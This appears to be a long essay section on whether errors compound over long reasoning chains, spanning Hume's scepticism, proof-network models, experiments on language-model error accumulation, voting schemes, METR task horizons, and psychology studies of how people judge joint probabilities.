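In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume began by arguing that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes in applying them, so nobody should be more than fairly confident in the total of a long column of figures. A long sum consists of small additions, and if each of these were certain, the total would be too. Hume therefore concluded that even the small additions are only probable.

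Hume then turned from the length of an argument to the number of times one can doubt it. Suppose I judge that something is probable. I remember that my judgment has failed before, so I lower my confidence. But my estimate of how often I fail is also a judgment that may be wrong, so I should lower my confidence again, and so on without end. Hume argued that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, however small, so reason seems to require "a total extinction of belief".

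This conclusion does not follow mathematically. Suppose the first doubt removes 5 percent of my confidence, the next removes 0.5 percent of what is left, the next 0.05 percent, and so on. There are infinitely many reductions, but my confidence never falls below 94 percent of its original level. Hume would need a reason to think the doubts do not shrink like this.

Doubting my own reliability need not lower my confidence, because I may have underestimated myself. If I think I am right 95 percent of the time, and then decide that the true figure is equally likely to be 90 or 100, the average is still 95.

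Checking, as opposed to mere doubting, usually brings new evidence. Hume says so himself a few paragraphs earlier, where a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident again when his friends approve it. Take the twenty-step chain that is sound with probability 0.358, and a checker who notices 80 percent of unsound chains and never raises a false alarm. If the checker finds nothing, the probability that the chain is sound rises to

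0.358 / (0.358 + 0.642 × 0.2) ≈ 0.74.

A second checker who also finds nothing raises it to about 0.93, provided the two do not tend to miss the same mistakes.

Hume's own answer was that nobody could really be persuaded by the sceptical argument, though he could find no error in it. He thought that after the first doubt or two, the thinking becomes strained and unnatural, and the ideas grow too faint to affect belief. He wanted the example to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. He also claimed, offering only his own observation as evidence, that a subtle argument convinces people less the more effort it takes to follow. If that holds for raters, long rationales might make them less trusting, which would weigh against the worry that they accept too many.

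### Proofs as networks

Mathematicians believe long proofs, although the product rule seems to give them little reason to. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, later retitled *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, look for an explanation in the structure of proofs. A claim in a proof may rest on several earlier ones, and many later claims may use the same lemma, so the links between claims form a network rather than a chain.

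Viteri and DeDeo also assume that a claim gains credibility both from the claims it follows from, which is deduction, and from plausible claims that follow from it, which they call abduction. For example, people don't need a proof to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, so a set of axioms becomes more credible if it leads to this result.

Their model is a simulated reader who, at any moment, either believes or disbelieves each claim. The reader keeps reconsidering each claim in the light of its neighbours, meaning the claims it rests on and the claims that rest on it. If a link has error rate ε, a believed neighbour multiplies the claim's odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and a disbelieved one divides them by the same amount. At an error rate of 5 percent, this factor is 19. Starting from even odds, one believed neighbour raises a claim's probability to 95 percent, and two raise it to 99.7 percent, or odds of 361 to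 1. One believed and one disbelieved neighbour cancel out. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of time the reader believes it.

Along any single route through the network, influence fades with every link, much as in the product rule. But the number of routes between two claims can grow as fast as the influence along each one fades. Once the error rate is low enough for this growth to offset the fading, belief spreads through the whole network, and confidence jumps from doubt to near certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this jump an epistemic phase transition, after the sudden changes in similar models in physics. It cannot happen in a single chain, or in a tree-like argument with limited branching.

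They ran the model on 48 proofs written with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and on four human-written texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conics, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The jump came at an error rate of very roughly 10 percent. At 1 percent, belief in the final theorem was above 99 percent for most of the Coq proofs. It was 98.9 percent for the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims, whereas multiplying 0.99 by itself 12,407 times gives less than one in 10⁵⁴. Spinoza's *Ethics* was lowest, at 90.6 percent. Wiles's proof reached 94.1 percent, partly because a text written for experts omits some mentions of common lemmas, which leaves fewer links.

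The two kinds of reasoning have to be in balance. If the reader trusts abduction too much, belief in the whole proof depends on belief in the conclusion, and good axioms can no longer overcome doubts about the conclusion.

These results assume that the reader starts out mildly inclined to believe the proof. A more sceptical reader can end up disbelieving parts of it. The results also assume that neighbouring claims in the network provide separate support, even when they rest on the same lemma. Viteri and DeDeo did not test whether people update their beliefs this way.

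More importantly, the model describes how confident a reader becomes, not how confident the reader should be. Viteri and DeDeo say that readers could come to believe a theorem with a logical error just as explosively, and they had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison. Their case for several routes to one conclusion does bear on truth. Two independent arguments of k steps both fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)², while a single chain of 2k steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ. With ten steps and a 5 percent error rate, these are the 0.161 and 0.642 from before. But a reader can also feel sure because the lines of an argument agree with one another, even when they are wrong, as in the cyclist's rationale.

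### A test for when to multiply

What the product of the per-step probabilities can be used for depends on what happens to the claim if exactly one step is wrong.

Multiplying the per-step probabilities gives the right answer when one wrong step would make the claim certainly false. This is true of "every line of this rationale is correct", and of "this plan will work" if the plan needs every stage and has no fallback. Each factor must be the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, as in the previous section.

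If the conclusion could be true even when a step is wrong, the product of the step probabilities is a lower bound, provided that those probabilities are not too high. Most conclusions are like this, including the final answer to a problem when the rater has no key. A better estimate adds the chance that the conclusion is true even though the chain is not sound. For a forecast, it also helps to merge some stages and estimate again. If the result changes a lot with the number of stages, the step probabilities are probably off. Another useful check is to estimate the opposite outcome in stages. If the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to far less than 100 percent, some routes are missing from both lists.

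The product of the step probabilities doesn't matter when something outside the chain settles the claim. Anyone who times the cyclist's day leg by leg can be confident of 15:00, however many steps somebody else's rationale took. Similarly, a rater with an answer key can ignore the product when marking only final answers, but not when vouching for every line.

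## Whether errors compound in machine reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University that this method dooms long answers. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, mentions independence only in brackets.

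This is the product rule with tokens in place of steps. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun later called independence a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats it as an open empirical question whether errors are independent and impossible to correct.

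The argument also assumes that e stays the same as answers get longer. The size of e matters as much as the shape of the curve. If about one token in 14,400 is a fatal error, half of all 10,000-token answers will be correct. A model with a lower error rate will get more than half of them right, even if its success rate falls exponentially with length.

Whether an error is fatal depends on what the answer is for. Suppose a model writes line 2 of the cyclist's solution and then adds, "No, she spends longer at the slower speed, so the average is 24." The text will contain a false statement but still give the right arrival time.

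### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that a single error rate lumps together very different tokens. They separate k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the other n − k, which grammar and nearby text largely determine. If the two kinds have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

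Fang and colleagues found that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. Suppose these key tokens are wrong 1 percent of the time and the others never are. A 1,000-token answer would then have about 90 key tokens and be correct about 40 percent of the time. With a 1 percent error rate on every token, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

That is a big improvement, but the curve is still exponential if key tokens remain 9 percent of the text. It flattens only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. The table shows the chance of a correct answer, starting from 90 key tokens in each case.

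| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow less than proportionally with length, reasoning that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for some tasks, but the 9 percent figure doesn't support it. If the share of key tokens is stable, as they also say, the first row applies. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

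Part of a solution can also determine whether the answer is right without depending on distant text. The "25" in the cyclist's solution makes the answer wrong, but it comes from two speeds in the short problem just above it.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that models do better on grade-school mathematics when they write several solutions and the most common final answer is chosen. In one study, this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Voting can help under LeCun's formula too, although Arbuzov and colleagues think uniform compounding would only produce more failures. If 36 percent of solutions are sound and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer still gets the most votes.

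Their account of clustering is more convincing. After a wrong key token, a model tends to continue in a way that fits the mistake, so the text stays fluent and further errors follow from the first. The cyclist's solution does this from line 3 onwards. Because errors cluster in this way, a model can make many in total and still produce a fair number of sound chains, but clustering doesn't make the first error any less likely.

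### Accuracy over a long running sum

The most direct test of a constant error rate is the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the total and reported the result. The model did not need outside knowledge or a plan of its own. In the main experiment it had to answer without giving a rationale.

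The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of runs would still have been free of mistakes. A 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95.5 percent per turn.

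The first turn may not be representative, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But accuracy kept falling on later turns. To investigate the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the record contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

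Length and self-conditioning affect pⁿ differently. Steps become less reliable as a chain gets longer, even when all earlier steps are correct, so a p measured on short chains overestimates the share of long chains that are sound. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake has made the chain unsound, so it cannot change how many chains are sound. But it lowers the average step accuracy over all chains, which makes that average too low to use as p. It also makes a correct final answer less likely after a mistake.

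Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they could write a rationale before each answer, as they had been trained to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The rationales did not refer back to those answers, and the record did not include the earlier rationales. The result therefore concerns mistakes in previous turns, whereas a wrong step earlier in the same rationale remains in the model's context, and later steps usually depend on its result.

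Rationales also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a rationale, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than about six words. With a rationale, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. The task is artificial, and the models date from 2025. A model might also add numbers in parallel instead of one after another, but a test with chains of matrix multiplications gave a similar pattern.

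### Finding and repairing mistakes

LeCun's argument is weakest if models notice their mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues describe correction partway through an answer as routine, but they cite only an online discussion. The hand-labelled physics solutions give some better evidence. In eight of the 24 that reached the correct answer despite an error, the model corrected the error or made it only while exploring. This shows that models can correct their errors, but not how often they fail to.

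On every turn, Sinha and colleagues told the model to check its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate it from the whole history. The Gemma3 models, which wrote rationales, did better at first, but the checking used up the space available for text, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without it. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

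A checker that makes mistakes can do more harm than good. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of its steps right, then rechecks each one and repairs 80 percent of the wrong ones. If it never spoils a correct step, per-step accuracy rises to 99 percent, and the chance that twenty steps are all correct rises from 36 to 82 percent. If it spoils 2 percent of the correct steps, that chance is about 56 percent. If it spoils just over 4 percent, checking no longer helps, because correct steps are nineteen times as common as wrong ones. For a model that starts at 99 percent per step, a checker with the same repair rate helps only if it spoils less than about 0.8 percent of correct steps.

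In the running-total task, models stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the record, and this helped more than checking did. They could drop earlier turns because each new total depends only on the previous one, but a proof that uses line 3 again in line 40 has to keep line 3.

Self-conditioning may also matter outside artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that roughly 20 percent of those on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with the agents repeating earlier mistakes until they failed. Their judgment relies on other people's notes, however, and an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach.

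### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) stopped errors from accumulating by combining very small steps with votes. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models had managed five or six disks in one go but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

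They made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model proposed a move and the resulting position, and the system sampled new proposals until one was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all wrong proposals agree with one another. If each proposal is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the correct one then wins with probability

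pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each proposal for a step is correct 95 percent of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, the vote picks the correct answer about 99.985 percent of the time. The chance of getting twenty such steps all correct is 99.7 percent, compared with 36 percent without voting, and each step takes only 3.3 proposals on average.

Short answers in the Hanoi experiment had an error rate of around one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, using a single proposal per move would solve the puzzle less than once in 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Each additional vote cuts the error rate per move about a thousandfold, so a chain a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

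Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with a lead of three, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long rationales. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In their preliminary tests, as the number of disks increased, the error rate per move stayed about the same. This fits the finding that a long record can harm accuracy, since the model was never given one.

The votes help only if the samples do not all make the same mistake. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. This rules out strong dependence between errors, but errors were so rare that the test could easily have missed a few difficult moves. The full run did contain such moves, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two proposals for a move were also both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the answers were long or badly formatted.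 Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. The system therefore discarded overlong and misformatted answers and asked again.

If a step is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes an error more likely. With p at 40 percent and a single popular wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the correct answer to 23 percent. This may be part of why voting helped so little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running total. They also left the earlier answers in view, so a wrong total that won one vote would affect every later sample.

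The experiment shows that small errors need not add up over a long task. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, knew in advance what counted as one step, and could compare proposals exactly. A model reasoning through a new problem usually has to find the steps itself, and two correct versions of a step may look quite different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that also divides up the work itself.

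### Failure rates on longer tasks

The half-life model of Ord also makes a prediction that is easy to check. It concerns an agent's time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. If T is this 50 percent horizon and the failure rate is constant, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives

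t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 T.

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be a little under a third of the 50 percent horizon, because three tasks in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success, will all succeed about 51 percent of the time. The 90 percent horizon should be about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

When Ord wrote in 2025, the best model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would give an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord considered the two figures close enough, given the noise.

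Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from Anthropic, fits a constant rate less well. In May 2026 METR put its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more. Under a constant rate, its 80 percent horizon would be at least 5 hours and 9 minutes, but in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave it as 3 hours and 6 minutes, at most 19 percent of the 50 percent horizon.

Tasks of mixed difficulty could produce this gap even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 4.5 hours on half of the tasks and 125 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 80 percent of 3.1-hour tasks and 50 percent of 16-hour tasks. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the easy ones keep the success rate from falling much further, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems.

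The curve that METR fits may also explain some of it. METR fits a single S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and reads both horizons from it. If the curve has slope β, the ratio of its 80 percent horizon to its 50 percent horizon is 4^(−1/β). A slope of 1 gives a ratio of a quarter, so a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours goes with an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. A ratio of 19 percent corresponds to a slope of about 0.84. Zhao shows that a curve of this kind with a ratio below a quarter is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

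Finally, there may be too few long tasks to estimate the upper end of the curve well. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A few results on the longest tasks could change the slope, and so the ratio of the two horizons. The comparison is therefore only modest evidence against one constant rate for the whole set of tasks, and little evidence of what happens during any one task.

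Ord later gave up the constant failure rate because agents did worse than it predicts on tasks shorter than their 50 percent horizon and better on longer ones. Claude Mythos Preview also did worse than predicted on shorter tasks. Human results fit a constant rate even less well. About half of the human attempts in METR's data succeeded at 1.5 hours, and more than 20 percent still succeeded at 12 hours. In his 2025 essay, Ord says a constant rate predicts 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but the method he recommends there, squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles, gives only 0.4 percent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

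Repeated attempts at the same tasks help show how much of the pattern comes from mixed difficulty. According to work by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. Some tasks therefore seem to be much harder for a given model than others, and trying again will not help much on those.

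Zhao used such repetitions for the test described earlier. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, a model should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. For a typical leading model, the single task with the same chance of success as the two one-hour runs was only about 1 hour and 26 minutes long in METR's newer data, and 1 hour and 19 minutes in the older data. This suggests that failure rates rise within a task. There was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model.

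The evidence for a rise is less secure than the lack of evidence for a fall. Comparing runs from different batches gave a clear result for all five leading models in the older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result was not clear for any of the ten leading models in the newer data. Tasks might also get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, which would look like a rise. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, although Zhao reports having checked it. A better experiment would stop the same task at several points and run each version many times.

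### When the product is too low and when it is too high

Suppose a laboratory finds that a model gets 95 percent of steps right on short problems and wants to know how often its twenty-step rationales are sound. Multiplying the per-step rates gives 36 percent. The true figure would be higher if the problems varied in difficulty, because the mistakes would fall mostly on the hard ones. It would also be higher if the model repaired its mistakes and rarely spoiled correct steps. Sampling each small step several times and taking a vote could raise it almost to 100 percent, but most rationales come from a single attempt.

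The figure would be lower if accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as it did for the smaller models in the running-total task, or if a problem's later steps were harder than its early ones. Self-conditioning would not change the number of sound chains, but it would make the unsound ones more likely to end in a wrong answer.

These effects vary so much between models and tasks that the product of per-step accuracies is a poor substitute for counting errors. In the physics solutions, 107 of 237, or 45 percent, had an error or a wrong final answer. That supports claim 1 for hard questions and the three models that answered them. It doesn't show that every long rationale is suspect, and GPT-5's 2,176 additions are a good reason to doubt such a general claim.

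## What experiments show about judging joint success

Claim 2 is that people do not sense how often at least one event in a long series of likely events will go wrong. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested a more general version by asking people how likely several events are to all happen. The answers are usually too high, but how much too high depends a good deal on the people and the events.

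### Overestimation and the conjunction fallacy

If two independent events each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that both happen is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An estimate of 0.7 is a conjunctive overestimation because it is higher than the product rule allows. An estimate of 0.85 is also an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a conjunction more probable than one of its components. This can never be correct, even if the events are not independent, because whenever both happen, each of them happens.

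With independent events, anyone who commits the conjunction fallacy overestimates the joint probability, but many people can overestimate it without committing the fallacy. For two events at 0.8, an estimate between 0.64 and 0.8 is too high but doesn't commit the fallacy, because it doesn't exceed the probability of either event. For twenty steps at 95 percent, the range is 0.358 to 0.95. A person who thinks such a chain is 90 percent likely to be sound overestimates by a factor of two and a half without committing the fallacy. The number of people who commit the fallacy is therefore a poorer measure of overestimation as the number of events grows.

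If two events that each have a probability of 0.8 tend to happen together, the probability of both happening could be 0.7. An experimenter therefore needs to use clearly independent events, like spins of separate wheels, or ask participants how likely the second event is once the first has happened.

Many studies of the fallacy don't involve a series of stages. *From is to ought, and back*, a paper on how psychologists study reasoning, gives an example in which most physicians judge that a patient with a blocked lung artery is more likely to have both breathlessness and one-sided paralysis than to have one-sided paralysis. Critics have suggested that people may read "paralysis" on its own as "paralysis without breathlessness", or may hear "x and y" as "y, assuming that x". These objections are weaker when the question is whether three arrows will all stop in the dark part of a wheel.

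### Choosing between bets

In some early experiments, people chose between gambles instead of naming probabilities. In *Manipulating the attractiveness of a gamble without changing its expected value*, Slovic (1969) compared a gamble that paid out if one event of probability p occurred with a gamble that required four events, each of probability p^(1/4). Both gambles have the same chance of winning, because the four probabilities multiply to p. If p is 0.41, for instance, each of the four events has a probability of about 0.8. Fischhoff (1985) reports in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* that people were much more willing to play the four-event gamble.

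Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, also had people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a version with marbles. One bet was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most people preferred this bet, which wins with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red, which wins with probability 0.50. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws, with replacement, from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet wins with probability of about 0.52.

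The bet on at least one red marble loses only if all seven draws are white. White marbles make up 90 percent of that bag, so the probability of losing is 0.9⁷. Anyone who thinks 0.9⁷ is more than a half will make both mistakes. Seven draws is just past the half-length of 6.6 for 90 percent reliability, but most people bet as if seven were below the half-length.

The choices do not show how large people's errors were. Someone who thought 0.9⁷ was 0.52 would choose the same way as someone who thought it was 0.85. Picking the wrong bet also lowered the chance of winning by only about two percentage points, and a player who knew the odds might still have preferred a bag full of red marbles. Slovic's gambles had the same chance of winning, so people who preferred the four-event version did not reduce their chances.

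Tversky and Kahneman attributed the preferences to anchoring: people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little. They also argued that people will be too optimistic about plans with many stages and underestimate how often complex machines fail. That may be true, but the marble experiment did not test more than seven draws.

### Stating a probability

Asking people for a numerical estimate shows how large their error is. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations where a person has to choose correctly at each of several stages, such as picking the right transport for every leg of a journey. The average estimates Fischhoff quotes from this experiment and from Bar-Hillel's agree well with his own.

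| Three events, each with probability | Product | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | | | 0.08 |

All of these averages are far above the product but below the probability of a single event, so on average people overestimated without committing the fallacy. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at each stage instead of multiplying them. Few participants in Cohen and colleagues' own experiment can have done that, because adding three chances of 0.25 gives 0.75, and the average answer was 0.11.

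However, averages can hide large differences between people, and Fischhoff looked at his participants individually. He recruited 210 people for the main experiment through the student newspaper at the University of Oregon. Most of them judged spinners, which are discs with an arrow at the centre and a dark sector. For each question, they saw three spinners and estimated the probability that all three arrows would land in the dark. The instructions explained how to write small probabilities, for example that 0.006 means six times in a thousand.

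Fischhoff used twelve sets of three spinners. Four sets had a true joint probability of 0.125, four of 0.016 and four of 0.002. He reached each probability with several combinations of dark sectors. For 0.125, one set had three dark sectors of 0.5, while another had sectors of 0.25, 0.595 and 0.841. Some participants judged the spinners without a story. Others imagined a lottery that paid $100 if all three arrows landed in the dark, with the spinners turning either together or one after another. A smaller group saw three events with stated percentages instead of spinners.

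His test for the fallacy was lenient. For the spinners, he counted a joint estimate as a violation only if it exceeded the smallest of the three sectors by more than 0.02. Even so, only 47 of the 210 participants, or about 22 percent, passed on all twelve sets, and 26 failed on all twelve. The result surprised Fischhoff, who says he had not designed the questions to trick people.

Fischhoff called participants with no more than two violations coherent and those with ten or more noncoherent. About 45 percent were coherent, 27 percent were noncoherent, and 28 percent were in between. The coherent and noncoherent groups gave very different estimates.

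| True joint probability | Average estimate, all participants | Coherent | Noncoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.194 |

Few participants gave answers near the average of 0.322 in the top row, which combines people who were nearly right with people whose answers were more than four times too high. Fischhoff's main finding about the coherent participants is that they still overestimated the probability of the 0.002 events by a factor of at least five. But their average was only slightly too high when the true probability was 0.125, which is closer to the probabilities that matter for most reasoning chains.

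Some of their error on the rarest events also had little to do with combining probabilities. When participants later judged single spinners, their average estimates for the 0.002 sector were between 0.007 and 0.010. People seem to overestimate very small chances however they arise. Estimates for larger sectors were close to the true values, so misjudging sector sizes cannot explain the noncoherent participants' answers.

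The coherent group's accuracy also needs caution, because people were placed in that group for giving low estimates. Their average also hides variation. When the true probability was 0.125, they estimated about 0.20 for three equal sectors but 0.11 for sectors of 0.25, 0.595 and 0.841. A visibly weak component evidently made them more careful. A chain whose steps all look about equally reliable has no obviously weak step, so the 0.20 estimate is probably the better guide to how these people would judge it.

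### Other stories and other kinds of answer

The errors might have come from the artificial task, so Fischhoff tried several ways of making it more natural. He asked 115 people about a landfill containing toxic chemicals. For someone to become ill, the chemicals had to leak, the person had to be exposed to them, and the exposure had to cause illness. Spinners again represented the three risks. The average estimates were almost the same as in the main experiment, at 0.297, 0.141 and 0.077 for true values of 0.125, 0.016 and 0.002. It made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or somebody else.

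Then 43 of the same people made up events, such as an international event with a 75 percent chance of happening, and estimated the chance that three events from unrelated parts of life would all happen. When that chance was about 0.002, their average estimate was 0.128. People who often broke the rule on the landfill questions also tended to break it on their own events, with a correlation of 0.58. Apparently, these judgments depend more on whether a person understands how probabilities combine than on the scenario.

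Fischhoff tested whether people have a good sense of joint probability but are bad at putting it into numbers. Participants coloured dark sectors on blank circles to produce a given chance of winning. For a 25 percent chance with three equal spinners, each sector should be about 0.63 of the circle, but the average was only about 0.38, which gives a chance of 5.6 percent. For a target of 0.2 percent, the sectors needed to be 0.126 but averaged about 0.03, which made the chance of winning more than seventy times too small.

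The participants demanded too little reliability from each component. Someone who makes the same mistake with reasoning would accept steps that are too unreliable for the length of the chain.

The participants in the lottery groups also said what they would pay to play. For a 12.5 percent chance of winning $100 on a single spinner, they offered about $2.50 on average. For the same chance made up of three spinners, they offered more than $4 on average in every version. For a 0.2 percent chance, they offered 12 cents for the single spinner and more than 60 cents for every three-spinner version. The money was imaginary, and participants priced the three-spinner lotteries first, so fading enthusiasm could explain some of the gap. But the results suggest that people both misjudge a small chance and value it more highly when it is made up of several larger chances.

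Stated probabilities still exaggerate some differences between people. Averaged over all twelve sets, the noncoherent participants gave estimates five times as high as the coherent participants did, but were willing to pay only about twice as much. A study of estimates and a study of choices could therefore both show that people overestimate, but differ considerably in how much.

### Doctors judging two steps

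Expertise might help people judge events in a field they know, unlike the outcomes of spinners. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, surveyed 215 American specialists about events in their own fields. They were responding to a real case in which a child died of injuries from a prolonged labour after poor advice about the chances of success.

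In one scenario, a baby was coming brow first, a position that has to change before a normal delivery. Obstetricians estimated the chance that the baby would turn and the mother would then deliver vaginally. Afterwards they estimated the chance that the baby would turn, and the chance of a vaginal delivery if it did. In the other scenario, Arkes and colleagues described to lung specialists a 78-year-old smoker with a nodule in her lung. The specialists estimated the probability that the nodule was malignant and that a biopsy would reveal this, and then the probability of each part separately.

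The second estimate assumes that the first event has happened, so the product rule applies even if the events aren't independent. The doctors' estimates about babies and biopsies didn't have to be accurate either, because the researchers compared each doctor's joint estimate with the product of that doctor's other two estimates.

| Group | Physicians | Joint estimate too high by (percentage points) | Broke the rule |
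|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetricians, whole sequence first | 67 | 12.8 | 75% |
| Lung specialists, whole sequence first | 84 | 19.8 | 87% |
| Obstetricians, components first | 64 | 18.0 | 70% |

Across the three groups, 78 percent of the physicians broke the rule. This figure includes some who gave the sequence the same probability as one of its components, even though they put the other component below 100 percent. That is a mistake, but not quite the conjunction fallacy as defined above. About 12 percent of physicians rated the sequence as more likely than either of its components.

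In the third group, the two components came first, in an attempt to reduce errors. This order should have made multiplication easier, particularly as many of the figures were round numbers like 30 or 40 percent, but it did not significantly change how many physicians broke the rule. Only one physician out of 215 gave a joint estimate exactly equal to the product.

Arkes and colleagues conclude that the physicians either did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise that it applied. This seems likely for most of them, but a busy specialist could read the second part of the biopsy question as asking only how good biopsies are at finding cancer. The obstetric question was clearer and produced smaller errors when asked in the same order, so wording could account for part of the difference. Most people finished the survey in only two or three minutes, and their written answers may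 not match what they would do with a patient.

The study also shows why counting fallacies is not enough. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a physician who assigns 0.70 to each of two components and 0.69 to the sequence. The 0.69 is 20 percentage points above the product, 0.49, but it does not count as a fallacy because it is below 0.70.

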